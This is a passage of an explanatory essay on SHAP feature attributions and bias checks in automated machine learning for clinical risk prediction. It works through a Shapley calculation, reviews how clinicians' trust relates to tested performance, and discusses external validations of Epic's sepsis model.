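# SHAP explanations and bias analysis in automated machine learning, and whether they support clinical trust

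## What an automated pipeline produces, and how a SHAP value is calculated

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds prediction models with little human input. It prepares the data, tries many kinds of model, tunes them, and picks or combines the best. In medicine, the product is usually a model that takes facts about a patient, called features, such as age or a blood test result, and returns a diagnosis or the risk of some event. Many AutoML tools also chart which features drove a prediction, usually with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Some tools add a bias analysis, which compares groups of patients, such as men and women.

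AutoML first appeared in the medical literature in 2018. In *Clinical performance of automated machine learning*, Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2024) counted 82 clinical studies on 26 platforms up to July 2022. The median study met only 14 of the 27 items on a reporting checklist for clinical AI tools. Medical papers still tend to treat SHAP charts as grounds for confidence. For example, *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting brain metastasis in breast cancer* (April 2026) says SHAP turned its model from a "black box" into "an interpretable clinical tool", and predicts that this will increase clinicians' confidence.

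### From a spreadsheet to a ranked list

A hospital team with little training in machine learning might want to predict which newly admitted patients will die in hospital. Real teams have used automated machine learning (AutoML) to make similar predictions. In *Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work in an emergency department in Wenzhou, China, predicted death within 28 days from the records of 913 patients with septic shock. In *Automated Machine Learning in Predicting 30-Day Mortality in Patients with Non-Cholestatic Cirrhosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2022) used the AutoML platform H2O to predict death within 30 days for 932 patients with cirrhosis.

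The team starts with a table that has one row per past admission, one column per feature, and a last column for whether the patient died. Some values are missing because nobody orders every test for every patient. Most models need complete data, so the software fills the gaps first. *AutoPrognosis 2.0* (Imrie, Cebere and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinical tool of the same name that offers eight common ways of doing this. The simplest inserts the column's average, but the tool recommends a more elaborate one that fits a small prediction model to each incomplete column. The tool can then rescale the features and condense them into fewer columns. These steps don't check whether the team chose sensible patients or recorded deaths correctly. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that no package can stop a user from entering inappropriate data.

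The pipeline then searches for a model. AutoPrognosis has 22 methods for yes-or-no outcomes, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Most methods have settings that must be chosen before training, such as how deep a tree may grow. AutoPrognosis tunes eleven of these for XGBoost alone. By default it uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try based on the results so far.

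H2O uses a cruder search method. According to its documentation, *H2O AutoML*, the program trains a fixed list of models and then tries further settings drawn at random from a grid. The team only has to specify the data table and the outcome column. It can also set a time limit; otherwise, the program stops after an hour.

The software then ranks the models it has trained. By default, H2O uses five-fold cross-validation. It splits the rows into five parts, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and rotates the parts until every patient has a prediction from a model trained without that patient's data. For yes-or-no outcomes, it ranks the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect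 ranking.

The model at the top of the list is often a stacked ensemble, which combines the predictions of several other models. H2O builds one by collecting the cross-validated predictions of its base models and training another model, the "metalearner", on them. The metalearner gives each base model a weight of zero or more, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. In the worked example in H2O's documentation, which uses physics data, the best stacked ensemble has an AUC of 0.790, slightly above the 0.785 of the best single model, an XGBoost.

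Some tools rely almost entirely on stacking. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) introduced AutoGluon, which needs one line of code. In the paper's tests, AutoGluon made better use of its training time by combining models than by looking for a single best one. The benchmark study *AMLB* (2022) describes its three layers. Models in the first layer train on the data, models in the second train on the data plus the first layer's predictions, and the third layer combines the second layer's predictions. A patient's lactate result may pass through dozens of models before producing a predicted risk, and there is demand for explanations because no doctor could trace that path by hand.

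### What the team gets back

Simplatab, a no-code tool from Zaridis, Pezoulas and colleagues (2025), gives a fair idea of what a full automated pipeline produces. The user uploads a training file and a test file and picks options on a web page. The tool returns spreadsheets of performance figures, the trained models, SHAP charts and bias figures. The bias module compares groups on a feature the user chooses, such as gender, and checks for differences such as a higher rate of disease in one group. Zaridis and colleagues conclude that the tool makes machine learning more accountable and explainable in clinical settings, "thereby increasing trust".

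The performance figures are easy to misread. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, a September 2026 study of almost exactly the imagined team's problem, reports an XGBoost model that was right about 89.7% of patients at the usual cut-off of 50% risk. But the published figures imply that only about one patient in ten died, so predicting survival for every patient would have been about as accurate. At the 50% cut-off, the model identified 9% of the patients who died. Its AUC of 0.803 is more informative because it does not depend on any cut-off.

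AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can be high even if every predicted risk is double the true risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of death of 20% will die. A related measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), and lower is better. The model with the highest AUC may not have the best Brier score. In *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio*, a study of patients with sepsis, logistic regression had the highest AUC (0.699), but LightGBM, a tree-based model, had the best Brier score (0.146). That is only slightly better than the 0.148 obtained by giving every patient a risk of 18%, the death rate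 in the test set.

The figures also depend on which patients the model was tested on. Cross-validation and random splits test a model on patients from the same hospital and years as those it learned from. External validation tests it on patients from a place or period that played no part in building it. *Vasoactive–Inotropic Score Reduction Rate Is Highly Associated With Prognosis*, a study of patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood, split one intensive-care database 7:3 for training and internal validation, then tested its models on a separate database. Software cannot provide external validation by itself. Simplatab labels its run on the user's test file "external validation", but the label is accurate only if the team fills that file with patients from another place or period.

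### Dividing one prediction among its features

Suppose the team's model predicts a 60% risk of death for a new patient who is over 75 and has high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A feature attribution is a number for how much one feature, such as age or lactate, raised or lowered the model's output. The attributions for one prediction make up a local explanation, and a summary of attributions over many predictions is a global explanation.

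SHAP borrows its answer from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay each one fairly, work out how much profit rises when that person joins a group already at work, and average this over every group the person could join. The result is the Shapley value. For a model, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit:

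φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, and M is the number of features. S is any set of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, |S| is the number of features in it, and Σ means a sum over all such sets. v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the features in S, and v(S ∪ {i}) is its prediction when i is added, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction from adding i. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction they form is the proportion of all orders in which the features can be added where exactly the features in S come before i.

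With two features, a person can calculate SHAP values by hand. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for a patient with neither high lactate nor age over 75, 30% with high lactate only, 20% with age over 75 only, and 60% with both.

| Order of joining | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Age first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
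| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

Lactate gets 30 points and age gets 20. Together they make up the 50-point difference between this patient and one with neither feature.

High lactate alone adds 20 points and age alone adds 10, which together would bring the risk to 40%. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them evenly between the two. A reader who sees "lactate: +30" cannot tell that 10 of those points depend on the patient's age.

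In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) put a similar case to 34 people recruited online, and an even split was the most popular answer. In their example, disease risk rises from 20 to 80 in someone who has both a fever and a cough, and participants had to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms.

The stronger argument is Lundberg and Lee's proof that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The effects must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A missing feature must have an effect of zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution must not fall (consistency). An older method for decision trees fails the consistency condition because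 it considers features in only one order, that of the tree's splits. The proof does not settle what it means to treat a feature such as age as "missing" for a patient who has one.

Most models cannot take a blank, so the software fills in a value for each absent feature. It takes that value from a baseline, which is either one reference patient or a group of background patients that it averages over. Changing the baseline can change a patient's SHAP values. In the example, the baseline was a patient with neither feature.

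### Why real tools take shortcuts

Two features required four predictions, and each further feature doubles the number. In *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026), the AutoML model that separates Alzheimer disease from normal cognition uses 37 features. That makes about 137 billion combinations for each patient, too many to compute one by one.

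Kernel SHAP, one of the methods in Lundberg and Lee's original paper, avoids this problem by sampling. It draws some sets of features, fills in the absent features from the baseline, and records the model's prediction for each set. It then fits a weighted linear regression to those predictions, and each feature's coefficient is its estimated SHAP value. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they come closest to showing one feature's effect by itself. With ten features, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so in practice the explanation must match the model exactly for those two sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, restates the result that regression over all possible sets would return the exact Shapley values.

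Kernel SHAP needs only predictions from the model, so it works on any kind, including stacked ensembles. It is slow, and because it uses random sampling, two runs can give slightly different SHAP values for the same patient.

Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate SHAP values without sampling. A tree is a series of questions (is lactate above 4? is the patient over 75?) that ends in a number at a "leaf". When a question concerns an absent feature, the method of Lundberg, Erion and Lee follows both branches, weighted by how many training patients went each way. It tracks what proportion of all feature sets reaches each leaf in a single pass down the tree, instead of running each set separately. The computation therefore grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than doubling with every added feature. If a model adds up many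 trees, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its values for the individual trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

Much of Tree SHAP's popularity comes from that speed, but the method works only on tree-based models. It can't explain a stacked ensemble that includes a neural network. H2O, for example, draws its SHAP chart for the best tree-based model on the list instead, according to its *Model Explainability* page.

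### Reading the charts

SHAP values are often not in percentage points. A model like XGBoost adds up the outputs of its trees in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and converts the total to a probability only at the end. The SHAP software guide, in *waterfall plot*, notes that for XGBoost classifiers SHAP by default explains the total before conversion. In log-odds, lactate gets 1.57 and age 1.03 in the 50-point example, for a total of 2.60. An increase of one in log-odds raises a patient's risk from 10% to 23%, but from 50% to 73%, so a doctor who reads "+1.0" as a fixed amount of risk will be wrong for most patients.

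A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the bottom with the model's average output over the background patients. Each row above shows a feature, the patient's value for it in grey, and a bar for how much it raises (red) or lowers (blue) the output. Adding these effects to the average gives the prediction, which is marked at the top. The features with the largest effects are in the top rows. If there are more than ten features, SHAP's default plot combines those with the smallest effects in the bottom row.

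For the patient in the example, with the same reference patient as the baseline and percentages as the unit, the plot would start at 10%, rise to 30% with age and reach 60% with lactate. The model predicts 20% for a patient with the higher age alone. The plot reaches 30% after age because the bar for age also includes half of the combined effect of age and lactate.

The plot also doesn't explain why a feature raises or lowers a prediction. In the guide's example, a model uses census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance. The guide says that finding out why would take a deeper look at the data.

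A summary plot, or "beeswarm", shows SHAP values for many patients at once. Each row is a feature and each dot is a patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low value of the feature to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. Red dots on the right of the lactate row would mean that high lactate raises the model's predicted risk. Lundberg, Erion and Lee drew a summary plot for a model of death over 20 years in 9,932 Americans. Age ranked first, and its dots changed smoothly from blue to red. Most of the blood pressure dots sat near zero, but a long tail stretched to the right, so blood pressure raised the predicted risk a great deal for a minority of people and hardly changed it for the rest.

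By default, the chart orders its rows by the average size of each feature's SHAP values, ignoring their sign. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, this favours broad effects over rare but large ones. A blood result that is decisive for one patient in two hundred may therefore appear near the bottom of the chart or be left off it.

### Trust and reliance

Medical papers often print these charts together. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, whose subtitle refers to bridging the gap between performance and "clinical trust", uses a bar chart of average SHAP values, a beeswarm and a waterfall, and states that they meet key requirements for responsible AI in healthcare. "Clinical trust" could mean several things, which Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define separately in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*.

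They define trust as an attitude, the belief that a model will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the model's output changes what the person decides. A doctor may express strong trust in a model but never change a decision because of it, or may distrust the model and still follow it.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's and not when it is worse. Nicolson and colleagues studied clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, a task with a true answer. Suppose a sonographer estimates 28 weeks and the model estimates 31. If the true age is 31 weeks, switching to the model's estimate is appropriate and keeping 28 is under-reliance. If the true age is 28 weeks, switching is over-reliance. Reliance on a predicted risk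 of death is harder to score, because one patient's death does not show that a predicted risk of 60% was correct. It takes many patients to find out whether the doctor's or the model's estimates are more accurate.

So whether more trust helps patients depends on whether the model's estimates are better than the doctors' own. Suppose the team's model moves to another hospital and predicts a 60% risk of death for a group of patients of whom only 20% die. Doctors there who had estimated 25% would make their judgement worse if the chart led them to adopt the model's figure. The waterfall plot would look just as orderly, with lactate at the top and bars that add up, because it breaks down the model's output and contains no information about whether that output is correct. If the model were well calibrated and the doctors' estimates were poor, adopting the model's figure would help patients.

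The question is whether the SHAP charts and bias analyses that AutoML tools produce give clinicians good reason to trust a model, and whether seeing them leads people to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

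## The case for building explanations and bias checks into the pipeline

Supporters of built-in explanations argue that doctors are responsible for what happens to a patient, whatever software contributed to the decision, so they will not, and should not, base a decision on a number they cannot question. Feature attributions let doctors question a prediction by comparing the features that influenced it with medical knowledge and what they know about the patient. Few hospital teams include a specialist who can produce attributions, so supporters argue that the software that builds the model should also produce them. They make a similar case for automatic bias checks.

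### Answering for a decision

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers for and against requiring explanations. They found no consensus and doubt the requirement themselves, but they quote its defenders at length. One argument for it is that clinicians are responsible for weighing the evidence about a patient, so they must be able to "justify their reasoning and judgments". Another is that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an unexplained output may have no rational way to settle which is right.

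Take the patient from the earlier example, for whom the model predicts a 60% risk of death, and suppose the doctor's own estimate is 25%. Without an explanation, the doctor can only pick one figure or settle somewhere between them. Now suppose the waterfall plot attributes 30 points to high lactate, and the doctor knows that the patient had a seizure shortly before the blood test. A seizure can raise lactate for a while, and the model had no column for seizures. The doctor now has a reason to discount the prediction and can write it in the notes. (Simply subtracting the 30 points would be a mistake, since some of them depend on the patient's age.)

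The American Medical Association (AMA) makes a similar argument. The report behind its 2025 policy warned that unexplained algorithms remove the clinician's training and expertise from the decision, and that clinicians may feel compelled to act on information whose accuracy they cannot assess. According to *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025), the policy calls for explainable tools with safety and efficacy data to be the norm, with rare exceptions. A qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it, and an independent body, not the developer, should judge whether a tool meets that standard. Under this standard, a team could not call its model explainable just because the software had attached a SHAP chart. The policy also says that explanations cannot replace clinical trials and other evidence of safety.

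Regulators have their own version. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends several things that would make such a review possible:

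- a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm
- enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients
- validation results, including any groups in which performance varies or nobody has tested it
- information about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected inputs

A SHAP chart would help with the last of these but do little for the others. The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. An urgent sepsis alarm would therefore remain a regulated device no matter how good its SHAP charts were.

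### What AutoPrognosis offers

Imrie and colleagues designed AutoPrognosis 2.0 partly to meet these demands. They argue that accurate predictions alone do not earn the trust of clinicians or regulators. They list the lack of interpretability methods as a significant limitation of the first version, and the second version includes seven.

Besides SHAP, the seven methods include SimplEx, which explains a prediction with examples of similar patients. A doctor can judge whether those patients resemble the current one, much as doctors reason from earlier cases. The tool can also turn a model into a risk equation through symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the model's outputs. Some organisations, such as the American Joint Committee on Cancer, require explicit risk equations. The tool's equation is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original, so the two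 can give different predictions for the same patient.

Imrie and colleagues argue that explanations also help a team debug its model. A model can score well because it has learned a quirk of its training data, or because the data contain information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. The standard example, which Blackman and Veerapen also discuss, is a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Hospitals had been quick to give asthmatic patients intensive care, which improved their outcomes. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because their data would have shown the same pattern. A chart in which asthma lowered the risk would have puzzled any doctor who read it. A doctor would need to know what the model had learned before replying that it correctly predicted risk under the usual care and would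 mislead only someone deciding who needed that care.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated AutoPrognosis on diabetes. From UK Biobank, a study of about half a million people in Britain, they selected participants aged 40 or over without diabetes and used 109 features to predict who would be diagnosed within ten years. They measured performance with the C-index, a relative of AUC for events that happen over time, which gives the chance that, of two people, the one diagnosed earlier had the higher predicted risk. AutoPrognosis scored 0.888, and the best existing clinical score, a version of QDiabetes, scored 0.839. Little of the gain came from the automated search. A Cox model, a standard regression for this kind of outcome, scored 0.883 with the same features, and its confidence interval overlaps that of AutoPrognosis.

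The SHAP chart ranked HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months), waist size and body mass index among the top features. Imrie and colleagues took the broad match with clinical knowledge as evidence that the model was working as it should. The chart also included gamma-glutamyl transferase, a liver enzyme that earlier research had linked to diabetes but the existing scores did not use. Age and sex, which many scores do use, were missing from the top 20. Imrie and colleagues suggest that age may matter less because UK Biobank covers a limited age range, or because more young people now develop diabetes. It is also possible that blood sugar, waist size and other features already carry most of the information in age, but the chart can't show which of these explanations is correct.

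Imrie and colleagues then split the participants at the median HbA1c. The QDiabetes version that includes HbA1c was the best existing score overall, but in the lower half it scored 0.735, compared with 0.771 for the version that needs no blood test and 0.818 for AutoPrognosis. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the order is uncertain. They also ranked the features within each half, this time by effect size instead of SHAP. HbA1c came first in the upper half, while atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) came first in the lower half, followed by measures of body size. A clinician could use these lists to judge whether the features the model relies on make sense for a particular kind of patient.

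AutoPrognosis produces all this for users with only basic knowledge of Python or R. Raj, Kannath and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML accurately predicts endovascular mechanical thrombectomy in acute large vessel ischemic stroke*, likewise present AutoML with support for explanations as a way for experts in other fields to benefit from AI. They tested five AutoML tools on data from 156 stroke patients who had had a clot removed from a major vessel in the brain. They hoped to inform decisions about that risky procedure. The best tool correctly predicted the outcome at discharge for 88% of test patients, compared with 74% for the best conventional model.

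But the most important predictor was a brain-scan score from 24 hours later, and the most important predictor of disability at three months was disability at discharge. Doctors have neither when they decide whether to remove the clot. A stroke specialist with no training in machine learning could notice this from a ranked list of features, but not from the accuracy figure. This is probably the best argument for giving such lists to teams without machine learning specialists.

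### What clinicians say they want

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) takes its title from a common justification for interpretable models. It criticizes machine-learning papers for citing the demands of doctors and others without carefully considering what those people need.

In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% of 1,692 US physicians reported using AI. According to O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the most common uses were summarising research and standards of care (39%) and writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Doctors can check a draft note by reading it, but they can't check a risk score that way, so the survey doesn't show whether they would act on an unexplained prediction. Physicians ranked clear liability rules first among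 the regulatory actions that would build their trust, which fits the argument from accountability. However, 88% also stressed validation of safety and efficacy, and neither that nor liability rules require a SHAP chart.

Interviews get closer to the question. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German clinicians, most of them cardiologists, a prototype that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. The participants compared three explanations of one prediction:

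- a SHAP bar chart
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction
- an "anchor", a short rule giving the conditions under which the model predicts high risk

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the quick overview, and ten said it agreed with their own judgement. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, to matter most, and it was at the top of the chart. Many found the anchor explanation too simple. The counterfactuals interested some participants and worried others, including a cardiologist who feared that a lower predicted risk at higher haemoglobin might lead to an inappropriate transfusion.

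The participants also wanted information that a standard SHAP plot lacks. Some asked for normal ranges beside the patient's values, and some wanted trends. One said a risk of 83% means little by itself, but a tenfold rise would prompt an immediate call to the patient. Five said trust grows slowly through use, and explanations can help but can't replace that experience.

These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians like, but weak evidence that clinicians can use an explanation to catch a mistake, because everyone saw the same case and two senior cardiologists had already checked that it and its explanations were plausible.

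Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Twelve said agreement with their own reasoning builds trust. Four valued plausible explanations that could support or challenge their view. Participants saw more need for explanations in complex cases and for junior staff. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the need declines as clinicians gain experience with a tool.

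The researchers also showed participants correct alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons. The participants were mostly unconcerned, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This counts against the view that clinicians need attributions to check the basis for a model's predictions. If the reasons given with an alert matter little to clinicians, the alert serves mainly as a prompt to see the patient.

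### Bias checks by default

Six of the Australian participants wanted the tool to show how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased. A single performance figure can't show bias. Suppose 100 men and 50 women die, and a model fails to flag 10 of the men and 15 of the women. It has missed 17% of the deaths overall, but 10% among men and 30% among women.

The arithmetic in a bias check is easy, but someone has to think of doing it and know which errors to compare, and a team without a statistician may do neither. In Simplatab, the user only has to pick the feature that defines the groups. Supporters of automatic checks expect more teams to run a check if it comes with the software than if it needs an expert. That seems likely, given how much clinical AutoML studies already leave out of their reports, but it is still a prediction, and teams that run the check may still not act on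 the result.

Bias checks and explanations can be used separately. Blackman and Veerapen review arguments that bias may go undetected without explanations, but also the point that testers can compare a model's errors across groups without knowing how it works. Imrie and colleagues argue that interpretability gives people an opportunity to look for problems but does not guarantee fairness. In the example above, comparing errors would show that the model misses more women. Attributions might then suggest a cause, such as heavy reliance on a test that doctors order less often for women. An automatic bias check can cover only the groups and outcomes recorded in the table.

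### Which parts of the argument need evidence

Clinicians are responsible for their decisions by law and professional duty. Whether that responsibility entitles them to an explanation is an ethical question that experiments can inform but not settle. The other premises are empirical, and the argument for SHAP charts needs several of them to be true at once. For example, a doctor who is good at spotting implausible reasons gains little from a chart that misdescribes the model.

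| Claim | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|
| Clinicians are more willing to use a model that comes with explanations | They trust or follow the same model more with explanations than without them |
| The attributions describe the model that makes the predictions | The features with large attributions are the ones that drive that model's output |
| Comparing the model's grounds with medical knowledge exposes errors | Clinicians reject more wrong predictions with explanations, without rejecting more correct ones |
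| Teams without specialists can use the reports | Such teams read the charts correctly, and find and fix faults in their models |
| Automatic bias checks protect patients | More teams run the checks, the checks find the differences that matter, and the teams act on them |

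## The case for relying on tested performance or on readable models instead

Critics of SHAP charts mostly agree that doctors need good grounds for trusting a model. Some would rely instead on tests of how well the model predicts, and others would use only models simple enough for a person to read. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls these positions reliabilism and interpretability by design, and treats both as challenges to the predominant approach of explaining complex models.

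### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for relying on tested performance, and Blackman and Veerapen describe London as a figurehead for that side of the debate. London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still not sure why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to prescribe both because patients got better. London thinks the same reasoning applies to models. If careful tests show that a model is more accurate than the alternatives, patients benefit from it whether or not anyone can explain it, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain puts them at risk.

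London also argues that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible theory was false. By the same reasoning, a SHAP chart that fits medical knowledge is weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

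London sets a high standard for testing. Regulators would approve a model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test it on several sets of patients, compare it with doctors doing the same task, and run trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking it after adoption. A model supported only by a cross-validated AUC from an AutoML tool would meet almost none of these requirements.

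Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of the explanations themselves, which they say offer "false hope". According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for a single decision, because users often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and fall back on intuition. Suppose a heat map shows that an image model responded to the area around a kidney. The radiologist may assume the model responded to the kidney itself, but it could have responded to something else in the same place. Heat maps are more useful to a developer who looks at thousands of them, because a pattern across many scans can suggest a fault to test for.

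Other critics worry that such explanations give people a false impression that they understand a model better because they have seen a rationale for its output. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call this "ersatz understanding."

Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument about single decisions applies mostly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Columns in a patient's record are meaningful, so if an explanation highlights body mass index and glucose, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. AutoML tools that produce SHAP charts usually work on tables of this kind, so the reply applies to them.

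That is only a partial solution, though. Clinicians know what "lactate" means, but a large attribution for lactate doesn't show whether the model is responding to the patient's lactate level or to the doctor's decision to order the test, which doctors do when they are already worried. One of the most widely used models in American hospitals seems to have had this kind of problem.

### The Epic sepsis model

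Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model that regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

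Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts set to a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. After an alert, the chance that the patient had or would develop sepsis was only 12%. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

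In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had counted the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. The model had therefore learned, in effect, to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise and when.

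Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
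| Only those that also came before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which matters most to a doctor who wants a warning, the model ranked patients slightly worse than random guessing would. Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review.

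Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is fair regarding the number of alerts, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

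The company later cited studies of the same model in use, which it said had found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. A model that ranks patients poorly could still help if its alerts made staff look at patients earlier, so results like these matter more than an AUC, but they are hard to establish. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from 2026, notes that the evidence on deaths in its sepsis studies comes from non-randomised designs. One study of a different alert system found 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose teams confirmed the alert within three hours. But teams may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, which could improve survival even if the alert did nothing.

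Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had retrained it. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its results broadly agreed with the independent ones.

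At the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more cases or raised many more false alarms. The researchers excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against using the score.

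A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at nine hospitals in one health system without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions. With the definition used in training, it was 0.89, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test.

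The Epic case supports the argument for testing. Outside researchers found a serious weakness in the model by comparing its scores with outcomes, without needing an explanation of any prediction. But they found it only after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, which remained in use after they published the result. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

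### What an average leaves out

Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations cannot replace testing, but they call the choice between the two a false dichotomy because a hospital can have both. The best reply to London is that tests measure average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient.

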